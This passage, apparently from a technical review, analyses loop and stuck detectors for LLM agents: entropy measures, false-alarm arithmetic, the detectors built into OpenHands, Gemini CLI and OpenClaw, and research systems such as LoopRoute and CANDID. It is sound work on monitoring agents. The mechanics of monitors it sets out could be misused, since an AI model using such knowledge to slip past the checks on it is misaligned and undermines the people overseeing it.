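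In this study, "failure" means that a tool call returned an error, not that the agent failed the task. When an agent runs a test to reproduce a bug, an error may be the intended result. When Grotov and Malykh used their predictor to block risky calls and make the agent reconsider, the share of calls that returned an error fell from 21% to 15%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. They ran the comparison only once, so the drop in solved tasks could be noise, but the result doesn't suggest that reducing errors helps agents solve more tasks.

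*AlphaDiana* measured uncertainty from the models' own probabilities. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the run ended with a right or wrong answer. Some long, wrong attempts had low entropy throughout. The relationship between entropy and the number of tool calls also differed between harnesses (see the section on measurement), so a monitor could not assume that the same entropy value means the same thing across harnesses.

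### Varied output that ignores the task

*RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies agents during reinforcement learning, describes a failure in which the model's reasoning stops depending on the input even though the entropy of that reasoning stays stable.

Entropy can miss this because the total variety of a model's reasoning has two sources:

H(reasoning) = I(task; reasoning) + H(reasoning | task)

The first term on the right is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the task. The second is the variety that remains among attempts at the same task.

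Suppose there are eight equally common tasks. A healthy model always uses the right plan, which is different for each task. Its total entropy is 3 bits, all from the first term. A second model picks one of eight stock plans at random, whatever the task. Its total entropy is also 3 bits, but all from the second term. Within a single task, the second model has the higher entropy, at 3 bits compared with 0 for the healthy model.

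The rats on a high dose of scopolamine had a similar problem. They switched levers more often, but their choices stopped depending on the last result. For an agent, one can check whether different observations lead to different actions. A single run gives only limited evidence of this, because it rarely shows what the agent would have done if a tool had returned something else.

### Failures without narrowing

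An alarm for falling diversity would miss an agent that searches widely without making progress. An agent looking for the cause of a crash might read the logs, search the web, list some folders and run a few unrelated tests without getting closer to finding it. The entropy of its actions would be high. The rule from Khanal and colleagues might flag this agent, but it would also flag one that needed all those tools.

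Loops with changing arguments are harder to classify. An agent that searches for "config error", then "configuration error", then "error in config" is effectively repeating itself. Its entropy is zero when measured over tool names but at the maximum when measured over full calls. Using tool names would flag this agent, but it would also flag one that needs to read 20 different files. In the CodeGym experiments described earlier, near-duplicate calls were more common in successful runs, so treating them all as loops could reverse the signal again.

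Other agents fail by stopping early with a wrong answer, and these were the larger of the two groups of failures in the SWE-agent data. Such an agent may search, edit, test and submit in the same order as a successful one but fix the wrong thing. It may never loop, and a short run leaves little time to measure a decline in action diversity.

Early endings also become more common as tasks get longer. Khanal and colleagues counted the runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task. Such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. The harness may have stopped some of them for looping, using too much input or repeatedly failing to call a tool, and the counts don't separate these from runs that the agent chose to end. When the agent chose to stop, a monitor that waits for repetition may not have raised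 an alarm.

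## How often would an alarm based on narrowing be false?

Many ordinary jobs require an agent to repeat itself, so narrowing can trigger an alarm when nothing is wrong. If few runs are stuck, even a fairly accurate detector will raise more false alarms than true ones. Few false alarm rates have been measured, but a monitor that Cho and colleagues tested on coding runs flagged about 84% of the successful ones.

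### Good reasons to repeat

The table lists seven kinds of legitimate repetition. The entropy figures are for a typical window of 12 calls, for which the maximum entropy is 3.58 bits.

| Kind | Example | Entropy, tool names | Entropy, names and arguments | Do the results change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Checking every minute whether a build has finished | 0 bits | 0 bits | Sometimes |
| Retrying | Repeating a request to an overloaded server | 0 bits | 0 bits | Not until the server recovers |
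| Paging | Fetching pages 1 to 12 of a list of orders | 0 bits | 3.58 bits | Yes |
| Batch editing | Adding a licence notice to 12 files | 0 bits | 3.58 bits | Not necessarily |
| Editing and testing | Trying six different fixes, with a test after each | 1 bit | 2.29 bits | Usually |
| Monitoring | Checking every hour that a website is up | 0 bits | 0 bits | Rarely |
| Converging | Saving a draft and asking for a review, with nothing left to change | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |

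Paging, batch editing and edit-and-test cycles look narrow mainly when only tool names are compared. Comparing arguments too prevents most of these false alarms, but it misses agents that keep rewording a failed search. It also still raises a false alarm when an agent pages through a list by clicking "next", because the call is the same every time.

Polling is harder because the calls are identical, and until they finish, many jobs report only that they are running. In *Bug*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes a coding agent that started a command in the background and repeatedly checked its status. The command had finished, and the user could see its output in the terminal, but the status tool kept returning "RUNNING" with no output until the user cancelled the agent.

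That agent was stuck, but its calls and results would have looked the same as those of an agent waiting for a slow command. To distinguish the two, the monitor would need an estimate of how long the command should take.

Retries raise a similar problem. An agent that gets an "overloaded" error is right to wait and resend the same request, while one that gets "file not found" usually isn't. The wording of the error and the timing of the retries help distinguish these cases. A sensible agent might wait one second before the first retry, then two, four and eight. Entropy ignores the gaps between calls, so it would be zero both for this agent and for one that sends the request four times a second.

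A monitoring job may never show progress. If an agent checks a website every hour and the site stays up, the call and the result are the same for weeks even though the agent is working correctly. Each check shows that the site is still up, which is new information, but a program comparing the text of the results can't detect that. It has to be told that the user asked for the checks.

An agent's actions may also stop varying because its work is finished. Suppose one model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Early revisions may change whole paragraphs, and later ones only a few words. A harness can track this by turning each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and end the run once several drafts in a row are nearly the same and their measured quality has stopped improving.

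In this setup, lack of change is a reason to accept the answer. A narrowing alarm would also stop the revisions, but it would mark the run as failed and perhaps restart it. However, a draft that has stopped changing may still contain an error the critic missed, or be worse than an earlier draft.

### The rules that developers use

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a stuck detector that is on by default and can halt a run. It looks at events since the user's last message and reports the agent as stuck in any of five cases:

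- The same action brings the same observation four times.
- The same action leads to an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
- Two different pairs of action and observation alternate for six cycles.
- The model keeps running into errors about the size of its context window.

Exact repeats trigger the rules about actions, but low variety alone doesn't, which avoids many false alarms. Paging by number, batch edits and a series of different fixes wouldn't trigger them. But four checks on a build that reports only "running" would trigger the first rule, and three requests to an overloaded server would trigger the second.

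OpenHands also treats the agent's stated thought as part of the action. A polling agent that writes "three minutes so far" and then "four minutes so far" may therefore avoid a false alarm, but a stuck agent that gives a new explanation for each attempt may also go undetected.

The example in the documentation is arguably a false alarm. The user tells the agent to run a file-listing command five times in a row, and the detector reports the agent as stuck after the fourth run, even though the agent is following instructions.

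Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, checks for loops in three ways. According to comments in its code (Google, 2025), it counts repeated tool calls, searches for pieces of text that recur close together, and periodically has a language model judge whether the conversation is looping. The text search is turned off in code blocks because code often repeats when nothing is wrong.

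*loop guard.rs*, a file from another agent project, limits repeated calls to five in a row, a number copied from Gemini CLI. According to a comment in the file, a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never reaches the limit because each step is a different call.

DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, a metric for testing agents, counts identical calls anywhere in the run and treats three as mild repetition. An agent that reruns one test after each of three edits would therefore be marked as mildly repetitive. But repeated calls determine only 40% of the score, so they can't fail a run by themselves at the default pass mark of 0.50. By DeepEval's formula, an agent that makes the same call a thousand times gets 0.60 if the other two checks find nothing.

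### False alarms that users and developers reported

In January 2026, SandyTao520 (2026), a contributor to Gemini CLI, added a setting to turn off loop detection because it sometimes flagged productive repetition. A month later, SandyTao520 traced one group of false alarms to the language model that periodically checks for loops (*fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, 2026). The model had been flagging batch work, such as adding a header to many files or making the same change across a codebase.

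The checking model received only the latest turns, not the user's request, so its input didn't show that the user wanted the same edit everywhere. Its instructions made an exception for gradual progress within one file but not for work across several files. It also wasn't instructed to compare arguments, so edits to different files looked like the same edit. The fix was to include the user's request and instruct the model to compare file paths, line numbers and content.

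The timing of the checks also contributed to false alarms. The first check came at turn 30, and later checks could by default be as little as three turns apart. SandyTao520 moved the first check to turn 40 and raised the default gap to ten turns, which should reduce them but also gives a real loop more time to run.

Another Gemini CLI user, LyalinDotCom, reported a loop warning during a single slow search of a large folder (*Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*). No action had repeated, so the search's slowness seems to have triggered the warning.

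Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have reported similar problems. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the detector cut off an answer because it contained a network address in binary with a long run of zeros. The reply on Cursor's forum agreed that the pattern was valid. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user got the loop error after asking an agent to play a game, where repeating a move is often reasonable. A reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledges that the detector can raise false alarms during long tasks with many changes.

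These reports show what kinds of mistakes loop detectors make, but not how often they make them. The reports don't include the number of runs that the detectors handled correctly, and users are more likely to complain about an interruption than to notice a loop that a detector missed.

Some developers leave part of the work of preventing false alarms to whoever sets up the agent. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* allows an exception for a tool that repeats harmlessly. OpenClaw's *loop detection* is off by default, though a separate guard that also compares results is on.

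### A monitor that flagged most successful runs

Cho and colleagues measured how often a monitor was wrong by replaying recorded runs to it one step at a time. The monitor tracks the cycle rate, which is how much the agent returns to kinds of action it has already used, and the number of different kinds of action it uses. It also has a rule for agents that stay in the same state for five steps. It learns its thresholds from earlier runs and raises no alarms at the start of each new run. A high cycle rate with few kinds of action is close to what the narrowing hypothesis describes, so this is a fair test of that hypothesis.

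On SWE-agent, 85.9% of the alarms were on runs that went on to fail (the monitor's precision), and the monitor caught 95.5% of all failures (its recall). But 84.3% of all runs failed, so an alarm that went off at random would have been right almost as often.

By these numbers, the monitor flagged about 84% of successful runs. The test set was a fifth of the 2,000 runs, so about 337 of its 400 runs failed and 63 succeeded. The monitor caught 95.5% of the failures, or 322. If those made up 85.9% of its alarms, it raised 375 alarms, including 53 on successful runs.

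The alarms came 32% of the way through a run on average, so Cho and colleagues calculate that stopping each run at its alarm would have avoided 68% of the computation. It would also have ended 53 of the 63 successful runs, lowering the success rate from about 16% to 2.5%.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem, reporting that flagging every run would give a slightly better F1, a score that combines precision and recall, than their monitor does (0.914 against 0.904). They also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of runs that fail. For a fuller set of features, it is 0.66 at about the point where the monitor goes off, which is better than guessing but well short of reliable.

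The next table covers all four datasets used to test the monitor. The share of runs that failed and the share of successful runs that the monitor flagged can be calculated from the precision, the recall and the "lift", which is how many times more often an alarm is right than a random guess.

| Dataset | Runs that failed | Precision | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 84% |
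| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 37% |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 65% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 16% | 16.0% | 100% | 100% |

On SWE-smith, the monitor flagged every run. It would have saved 83% of the computation there, but only by stopping every agent, successful or not, about a sixth of the way through. On the retail tasks, it flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones, so stopping the flagged runs would have been worse than ignoring the alarm. Only the airline results show a useful difference between successful and failed runs.

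Cho and colleagues attribute the poor results to maps of the agent's behaviour that are too coarse to separate the ways runs fail. That may be true of SWE-smith, which has nine kinds of action. It doesn't explain the gap between the customer service tasks, because airline, where the monitor did best, has 17 kinds and retail has 18.

In all these figures, an alarm counts as correct if the run failed, whether or not the agent was stuck. In the SWE-agent data, about 44% of failed runs were long runs in which the agent was stuck editing. If the test set had the same mix, at most 148 of the 375 alarms, or about 40%, were on such runs.

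A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Cho and colleagues tested four thresholds for the cycle rate alone on SWE-agent. The share of successful runs flagged can again be calculated from their precision and recall.

| Cycle rate above | Precision | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average point of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 71% | 39% of the run |
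| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% | 59% |

The paper suggests using the strictest threshold to reset an agent automatically, since none of its alarms were false. But that threshold caught only 38 of the 337 failures, and there were only 63 successful runs in which it could have raised a false alarm. No false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

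The threshold may also mostly select very long runs. If the cycle rate is the share of steps that return to an earlier kind of action, the rate for an agent using seven kinds can't exceed 0.957 until it has taken more than 160 steps. A limit on steps might work as well.

Cho and colleagues suggest the loosest threshold, 0.750, for alerting a person. It would have triggered an alert in 332 of the 400 runs, so relying on it would be little better than checking every run.

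### When few runs are stuck

Precision depends on how common the problem is, so a figure from a benchmark where most runs fail doesn't carry over to a system where most succeed. If p is the share of runs that are stuck, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Sensitivity is the share of stuck runs that the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs that are not stuck that it flags anyway. Specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

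Suppose 2% of runs are stuck, and a detector much better than the monitor above has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are stuck, and the detector catches 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 runs. Of its 670 alarms, 490 are false, or about 73%.

The share of the same detector's alarms that are right depends heavily on how many runs are stuck. If 10% of runs were stuck, 67% of its alarms would be right, but if 0.5% were stuck, only 8% would be. With 2% of runs stuck, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half its alarms to be right and 99.8% for nine in ten to be right.

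Cho and colleagues' monitor does far worse by this calculation. If it kept its SWE-agent error rates in a system where 2% of runs failed, about 2.3% of its alarms would be correct, down from 85.9%, and it would still flag most of the successful runs.

Legitimate repetition alone can produce all the false alarms a detector is allowed. If another 2% of runs are long polling jobs and each one triggers the detector, they would add 200 false alarms per 10,000 runs, more than the 180 stuck runs it catches. Its precision would then be at most 47%, even with no other false alarms. An average over mixed work would also hide that people who run polling jobs get a false alarm every time.

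### Checking again and again

A detector usually checks a run many times, so even a low false-alarm rate per check can add up to a high rate per run. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the detector makes 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At that rate, if 2% of runs are stuck and the detector catches 90% of them, only about 9% of the flagged runs would be stuck. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per run, the rate per check would have to be only about one in 3,900.

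Checks on overlapping 12-call windows aren't independent, because one burst of similar calls can affect several windows in a row. The average is still 0.2 false readings per run, but they tend to come in groups, so fewer runs have a false alarm. If they come in groups of five, there are 0.04 groups per run on average, and about 4% of runs get a false alarm.

Counting only the windows that don't overlap would underestimate the rate of false alarms. A run of about 200 calls has roughly 17 such windows, which would suggest a rate of 1.7%. This count is too low because a burst of similar calls can begin anywhere, and a monitor that checks after every call will catch bursts that separate windows would split in two. Developers can avoid these assumptions by counting how many whole healthy runs set off the alarm, as Dubey did when choosing a threshold.

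### What each mistake costs

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost compared with a missed loop. Suppose a missed loop wastes $20 of model calls before a limit ends the run, and wrongly interrupting a working agent takes $5 of someone's time. If a flagged run has probability p of being stuck, interrupting it is worthwhile when

p × $20 > (1 − p) × $5

which means when p is above 20%. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity just about qualifies, since 27% of its alarms are right.

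But it may not be the best choice. Suppose the alarm also has a strict setting that catches 60% of stuck runs and flags only 0.5% of the others. The table compares the costs for 10,000 runs, 200 of them stuck.

| Setting | Missed loops | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 200 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Strict | 80 | 49 | $1,845 |
| Sensitive | 20 | 490 | $2,850 |

The strict setting is better overall, even though it misses four times as many loops. Switching to the sensitive setting adds 501 alarms, of which only 60 (12%) are correct, well below the 20% needed to justify an interruption. Across all of the sensitive setting's alarms, 27% are correct, but that figure is higher because it includes the more obvious loops that the strict setting would catch anyway.

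The sensitive setting is cheaper when a missed loop costs more than about 7.4 times as much as a false alarm. If each missed loop cost $200, for example, the sensitive setting would cost $6,450 and the strict one $16,245. A $50,000 loop like the accounting agent's would cost as much as 10,000 false alarms at $5 each, though a spending limit could catch that kind of loop without measuring diversity.

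False alarms can also cost much more than $5. Interrupting an agent that has nearly finished a day's work may lose that work, and if the agent was halfway through changing a database, someone may have to repair it. At $20 per false alarm, the sensitive setting would cost $10,200, far more than having no detector.

False alarms do less harm when the response to them is mild. In a change to Gemini CLI by aishaneeshah, *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, the first detection only sends the model a message asking it to confirm that it is making progress and, if not, to rethink its approach. A second detection ends the run.

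If such a message costs ten cents and always gets a stuck agent moving again, which is optimistic, the sensitive setting would cost about $467 and the strict one about $1,617, counting a message for every alarm, including false ones. A false second detection is still harmful, however, because it stops the job. The count of detections resets only when the user sends a new prompt, so two false alarms can stop a long batch job even if they come from different checks.

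## What else should a detector check, and what should an alarm trigger?

A detector that only measures repetition can't distinguish an agent waiting for a build from one rerunning a failed test. It can also check whether the result changed, whether the agent is back in the same situation, and whether earlier feedback had already ruled the action out. Each check requires more knowledge of the task than the one before it, and each misses some cases. The response to an alarm also matters, because several common responses stop the repetition without helping the agent finish.

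### Results that haven't changed

The check that takes the least computation compares each result with earlier ones. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has one detector for repeated calls with the same arguments and another for alternation between two calls. A third detector, for known polling tools, looks for repeated checks with no change of state. A build that moves from 41% to 42% shouldn't trigger it, but one that reports only "running" still could.

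The default thresholds allow some of that. OpenClaw keeps a history of 30 calls, warns at a count of 10 and blocks at 20, whereas OpenHands reports an agent as stuck after four identical results. An agent that checks a silent build once a minute would get OpenClaw's warning after about ten minutes. If the accounting agent with the $50,000 bill was making identical calls at three dollars each, a block at 20 would have stopped it after about $60. OpenClaw's documentation suggests that users who get false alarms raise the thresholds or turn off only the detector responsible.

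Another guard in OpenClaw checks for agents that return to the same loop immediately after their context is compacted. It compares the tool, arguments and result of the next few calls, three by default, and ends the run if they repeat. This addresses forgetting only when the repeats come quickly. The server agent in CodeGym did several turns of useful work between its searches, so a window of three would probably have missed it.

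A changing timestamp in the output makes all these comparisons fail, but loosening them also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues normally require identical results, but they also tried treating results as the same if they were at least 90% similar. The looser rule found 9% more loops from which the agent later recovered, but a model trained to avoid these loops solved only 20.0% of its tasks, compared with 25.9% under the strict rule. Perhaps the agent sometimes needed the small differences that the looser rule ignored, such as one changed number. The looser rule had only one test run, so some of the drop may be noise.

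### The same action in the same state

Repeating an action can be sensible if the state has changed, such as when someone has closed a door that the agent opened. Yu, Ma and colleagues therefore count how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state (*Stop Going in Circles*, 2026). Their system, LoopRoute, normally lets Jev choose the actions. Jev is a fast and cheap model that picks from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. If Jev proposes an action that the agent has already taken twice in the current state, LoopRoute rejects it and has a full language model choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev.

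LoopRoute identifies the state from a fixed set of things the agent can observe. In MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, these are the latest response, the description of the room and the agent's inventory. LoopRoute leaves out the step number and the history because they change even during a loop.

In one run, Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. Three actions in rotation have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions, and none of them occurs twice in a row. But the microwave returned to the same state on every cycle, so LoopRoute intercepted the third attempt to examine it. The language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev continued until the 100-step limit.

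A third repeat in the same state was a far better alarm than the monitors in the previous section. When Jev worked alone, it occurred in all 30 failed runs of ALFWorld (household chores), all 61 failed runs of MapReader, and 44 of 46 failed runs of a cooking game. It also occurred in 14 of 104, 3 of 39 and 7 of 54 successful runs, respectively, a false-alarm rate of 8% to 13%.

These were favourable conditions, though. In a small text world, a few fields can describe nearly everything that matters, and almost all the failed runs lasted the full 100 steps, which gave them more time to repeat something. A coding agent's state includes its files, running programs and any websites it uses, so choosing the fields is much harder. If the key leaves out too much, different situations look the same, and if it includes too much, no state recurs. Some of the state may also be hidden. An agent that keeps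 retrying an overloaded server observes the same error each time, even as the queue in front of it gets shorter. Yu and colleagues needed different fields for each of the three benchmarks, and a different way of counting for ALFWorld.

LoopRoute raised average success from 77.6% with Jev alone to 98.6% in ALFWorld, from 39.0% to 99.1% in MapReader, and from 54.0% to 84.1% in the cooking game, averaged across seven language models. Much of this gain comes from using a stronger model, since the language models did about as well or better when they controlled the whole run. The alarm helps by reducing how much the language models have to do, which cut the average cost per task by 31% to 71%, depending on the benchmark.

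Yu and colleagues also tested giving help at random moments, which is close to the control that would be useful for Duan and colleagues' terminal agents. With nearly the same number of actions by the language model, success in MapReader was 99% with LoopRoute and 74% with random help, and in the cooking game it was 86% and 75%. This is good evidence that the alarm helps, but timing may not explain the whole difference, because the random version handed over one action at a time instead of up to two.

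Adding a confidence signal didn't help. Having the language model also step in whenever Jev's reported confidence was low raised requests to it from 230 to 399 on 134 ALFWorld tasks, but the number of tasks solved stayed at 127.

No repetition check can prevent a loss caused by a single action. In the cooking game, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it made every choice but only 83 with LoopRoute. In the other 17, Jev had already lost the game with an irreversible action, such as ruining an ingredient.

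### A second look by a model

Agents that operate a desktop make states harder to compare, because two clicks on the same button may land a few pixels apart. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) use loose rules to flag possible loops, then ask a model to confirm them. The rules check the last five actions and the one the agent is about to take. They flag the third action of the same type near the same point on the screen, the third scroll or wait, or the third time the agent types the same text. They also check for repeated wording in the agent's responses and for cycles of two to four actions.

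These rules would flag an agent scrolling through a long page. CANDID therefore prompts the same local model that runs the agent to judge whether the agent is in a loop, based on the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed action. The prompt omits the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer. If the model confirms the loop, it generates four possible next actions. CANDID removes those that would continue the loop, and the model chooses from the rest.

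On 361 OSWorld desktop tasks with a 50-step limit, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.8% to 34.8%. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B went from 35.3% to 38.8%, but it also had a separate check against finishing too early, so only the first result isolates the loop check. The gain is small, but variation over the five repetitions would not easily explain it.

With the larger model, CANDID's loop check generated alternatives at 26.6% of all steps and changed the agent's action at about 15%. OSWorld has no labels for which steps belong to a loop, so we can't tell how many of these changes were justified.

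A model that judges its own run may repeat its own mistake. If an agent keeps clicking a switch because it misreads the screenshot, the same model will probably misread it again when asked whether the clicking is useful. When Lee and Choi had the model check whether its own task was really finished, it wrongly approved the agent's claim to be done in 95 of the 112 runs that ended in failure. A different model might make different mistakes, but it also needs the right information. Gemini CLI's checker raised false alarms on batch edits partly because its input didn't include the user's request.

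### Negative feedback and progress

The closest match to the clinical definition of perseveration comes from Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*. They gave complete runs to Kimi-K2, a large language model, and had it mark every repetitive action. An action had to meet four conditions:

- It is the same as an earlier action, or does the same thing.
- It comes after the environment has given negative feedback.
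- It brings no new information and changes nothing.
- It does nothing to advance the task.

In their example, an agent opens a cabinet, sees that it is empty, closes it, and then opens it two more times. Both later openings count as repetitive. When the agent later finds a key and tries it on the cabinet, that attempt doesn't count, because the key has changed the situation.

If a monitor flags repetition only after negative feedback, it won't flag most polling and paging, since "running" isn't a failure message. Under a strict reading of that condition, it also won't flag the repeated server search in CodeGym, because the tool gave a valid answer every time. The monitor could treat an unchanged answer as negative feedback, but then it would flag the polling agent again.

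Judging whether an action advances the task is harder still, and sometimes impossible until the end. An agent that replaces a library throughout a program may have to edit 30 files before anything runs. Until then, every test fails, just as it would if the edits were useless. A monitor with access to the plan can count the files that remain. An agent searching for a proof or a rare bug may have no list of remaining steps to count, and the task could require a hundred failed attempts.

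It is also unclear how accurate the labels are. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the labels agree with a person's, and the judge, Kimi-K2, was also one of the agents in the study. It labeled finished runs, so it could use later events to decide whether an action had been pointless, which a live monitor can't do.

### Changing the situation

Card sorting and reversal learning suggest a more direct test than inferring from the log whether the agent would respond to failure. The harness could tell the agent that its approach isn't working, or change what its actions lead to, and then check what it does next. For agents, this test is only a proposal.

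The simplest response to an alarm works like the examiner's "incorrect". The harness sends the agent feedback from the log, such as that its last three searches returned the same server, and lets it continue. Lee and Choi tested something close to this in a variant of their system, where a model that detected a loop added a warning to the agent's next prompt, with a list of actions to avoid. The agent repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of these recovery attempts failed.

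That looks a lot like perseveration. But to use the warning as a test, we would also need to know how often agents that aren't stuck carry on after it, and these results don't include that rate. Suppose stuck agents ignore the warning 60% of the time and other agents 10%. The detector in the previous section raised 670 alarms, of which 180 were correct. Keeping only the alarms for agents that ignored the warning would leave 108 correct alarms and 49 false ones. That would raise the share of correct alarms from 27% to 69%, but it would also discard the alarms for 72 stuck agents. The test wouldn't help if polling agents sensibly ignore the warning as often as stuck agents do.

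The wording matters because the monitor, unlike the examiner, has no access to the rule. If it wrongly reports that a healthy agent's approach has failed, the agent may treat the report as true. At the points where Chen and colleagues judged a retry reasonable, Qwen3-8B retried about half the time when its history contained the earlier call. It retried only 20.6% of the time when the history instead contained only a note stating what the call would return. A confident statement about the result can therefore discourage retries that are worth making.

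The reversal experiments suggest changing the result instead. If an agent keeps checking a build, the harness could give a copy of the agent a result showing that the build has finished. An agent that was waiting should move on to the next job, while one that is stuck may check again. For an agent that keeps rerunning a failed test, the harness could substitute a different error and see whether the copy investigates it. Only the copy should get the false result, since the real agent might act on it and do damage. The harness doesn't need to carry out the copy's actions, so the test takes only a few model calls.

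To validate this, researchers would need runs that people have labelled as stuck or not stuck. They would make the same change in both groups and compare how often the agents adapted. An agent should count as adapting only if its new action uses what it has just learned. Switching actions shouldn't be enough, since the rats on scopolamine also switched often.

### Stopping the repetition

Chen and colleagues compared several responses on the same 300 CodeGym tasks with Qwen3-8B. The harness summarised older turns except where the table shows that it kept the full history.

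| Response | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Remind the agent when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Have it criticise its own work when it is stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| End the run when it is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Retrieve old records from a store | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
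| Keep the full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Train on the agent's own recoveries | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Add recoveries from other kinds of task | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Each response from the reminder to the retrieved records had only one run, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

When a blocker refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without the blocker (69.8%). The agent solved no more tasks than before, and the blocker saved no model computation because the agent still had to write out each refused call. Blocking looks very effective if we count only the calls that the harness carries out, because that count leaves out the refused calls.

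The blocker also refuses some useful calls. Without it, 29.9% of the agent's repeated calls returned something new.

Reflection did little better. Making the agent criticise its own work before continuing lowered the loop rate by only two points, and a plain reminder didn't lower it at all. This fits what happened to the desktop agents after a warning. A model that can't work out what to do next may also be unable to write itself useful advice.

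Ending runs that looked stuck saved about two actions per task, but the share of tasks solved fell by more than three percentage points. If that difference is real, roughly one in seven of the runs that would have succeeded were stopped because they looked stuck, though they would have recovered.

Blocking a repeated action can help when the agent has a good second choice. Yu and colleagues tested a version of LoopRoute that never called a language model and instead replaced Jev's repeated action with its next preference. In MapReader, this raised success from 39% to 62% and cut repeated steps from 5,462 to 42. The full system, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model, left 282 repeated steps but solved 97% of the tasks. Blocking alone solved fewer tasks despite less repetition because an agent kept from repeating an action may still not know what to do instead.

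### Treating the cause

If the agent is looping because it has forgotten what it did, the obvious remedy is to show it a record of its actions. In the table, agents solved more tasks with the full history than with any other response, though they looped far more than with the blocker. Retrieving old records from a store also seems to have helped a little. Neither method always works, since a long run eventually outgrows the model's context and a search of the store may return the wrong record.

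Training changes the agent itself. DeLoop, a method from Chen and colleagues, searches the agent's past runs for looping actions and pairs each one with the first later action in the same run that was different and didn't loop. For the server agent, this pairs the useless search with the later call that marked the server as visited. Training then raises the probability of the later action relative to the repeated one, given the history just before the repeat. Nobody has to label the right action or record whether the run succeeded.

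After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B rarely looped but solved hardly any more tasks than before. One reason is that it often learned to stop sooner rather than to find the right next step. At 250 points where the original model had looped, training cut the share of repeated calls from 15.6% to 6.0% and raised the share of final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%. The share of actions matching the one that had originally ended the loop stayed at about 20%.

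A short proof in the paper explains why a falling loop rate can mislead. Suppose that, after a summary, every action has at least a probability δ of being a loop, because the agent can't tell old actions from new ones. If it makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, the average number of actions it takes after the summary can't exceed

ε / δ

With δ at 0.25 and ε at 0.1, that is 0.4 actions per task. An agent like this can eliminate its loops only by doing almost nothing. A more aggressive version of the training cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 actions per task and solved 19.3% of tasks.

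Besides shortening the runs, the standard version also made the agent less likely to loop at the same point in a run. Among steps 6 to 10, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Giving up sooner was often harmless. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent usually answered within four steps, it succeeded in 30.1% of runs after an average of 2.7 actions, while the untrained agent succeeded just as often but took an average of 13.0.

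Larger models gained more. Qwen3-14B improved by about seven points, recovering most of what it had lost when the harness began summarising its history. Chen and colleagues also tested a version trained on several environments on other kinds of task. It looped less in all four additional environments, but its success rate rose or fell by no more than two points. In most of these cases, the agent looped because it couldn't do the task, so removing the loops mainly saved time.

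The response should therefore depend on the cause. A forgetful agent needs its records, an agent that isn't capable enough needs a stronger model or a person, and one without internet access needs someone to fix the connection. A detector that reports only "low diversity" doesn't help to choose between these responses. The alarm would be more useful if it also listed the repeated calls, their results, and which of those results were still in the agent's prompt.

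### Matching the response to the alarm

An alarm can be more sensitive when the response to it is mild. In LoopRoute, the response is to call in the language model, so acting too early only adds some model calls. On 60 additional tasks, Yu and colleagues compared doing this at the second, third and fourth attempt at an action in the same state. Calling the model at the second attempt solved 53 tasks with 1,006 requests, and waiting until the third also solved 53, with 833 requests. Waiting until the fourth solved only 47 and still took 975 requests.

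Early alarms did more harm with CANDID. When Lee and Choi changed its rules to flag a possible loop at the second similar action instead of the third, the smaller model's success rate dropped to 33.0%, almost as low as without CANDID. The response adds only about 10% to the time per task with the larger model, but it takes away the action the agent was about to choose, which is sometimes the right one. The choice of response should depend on how much harm it does when the alarm is wrong, and added computing time is only part of that harm.

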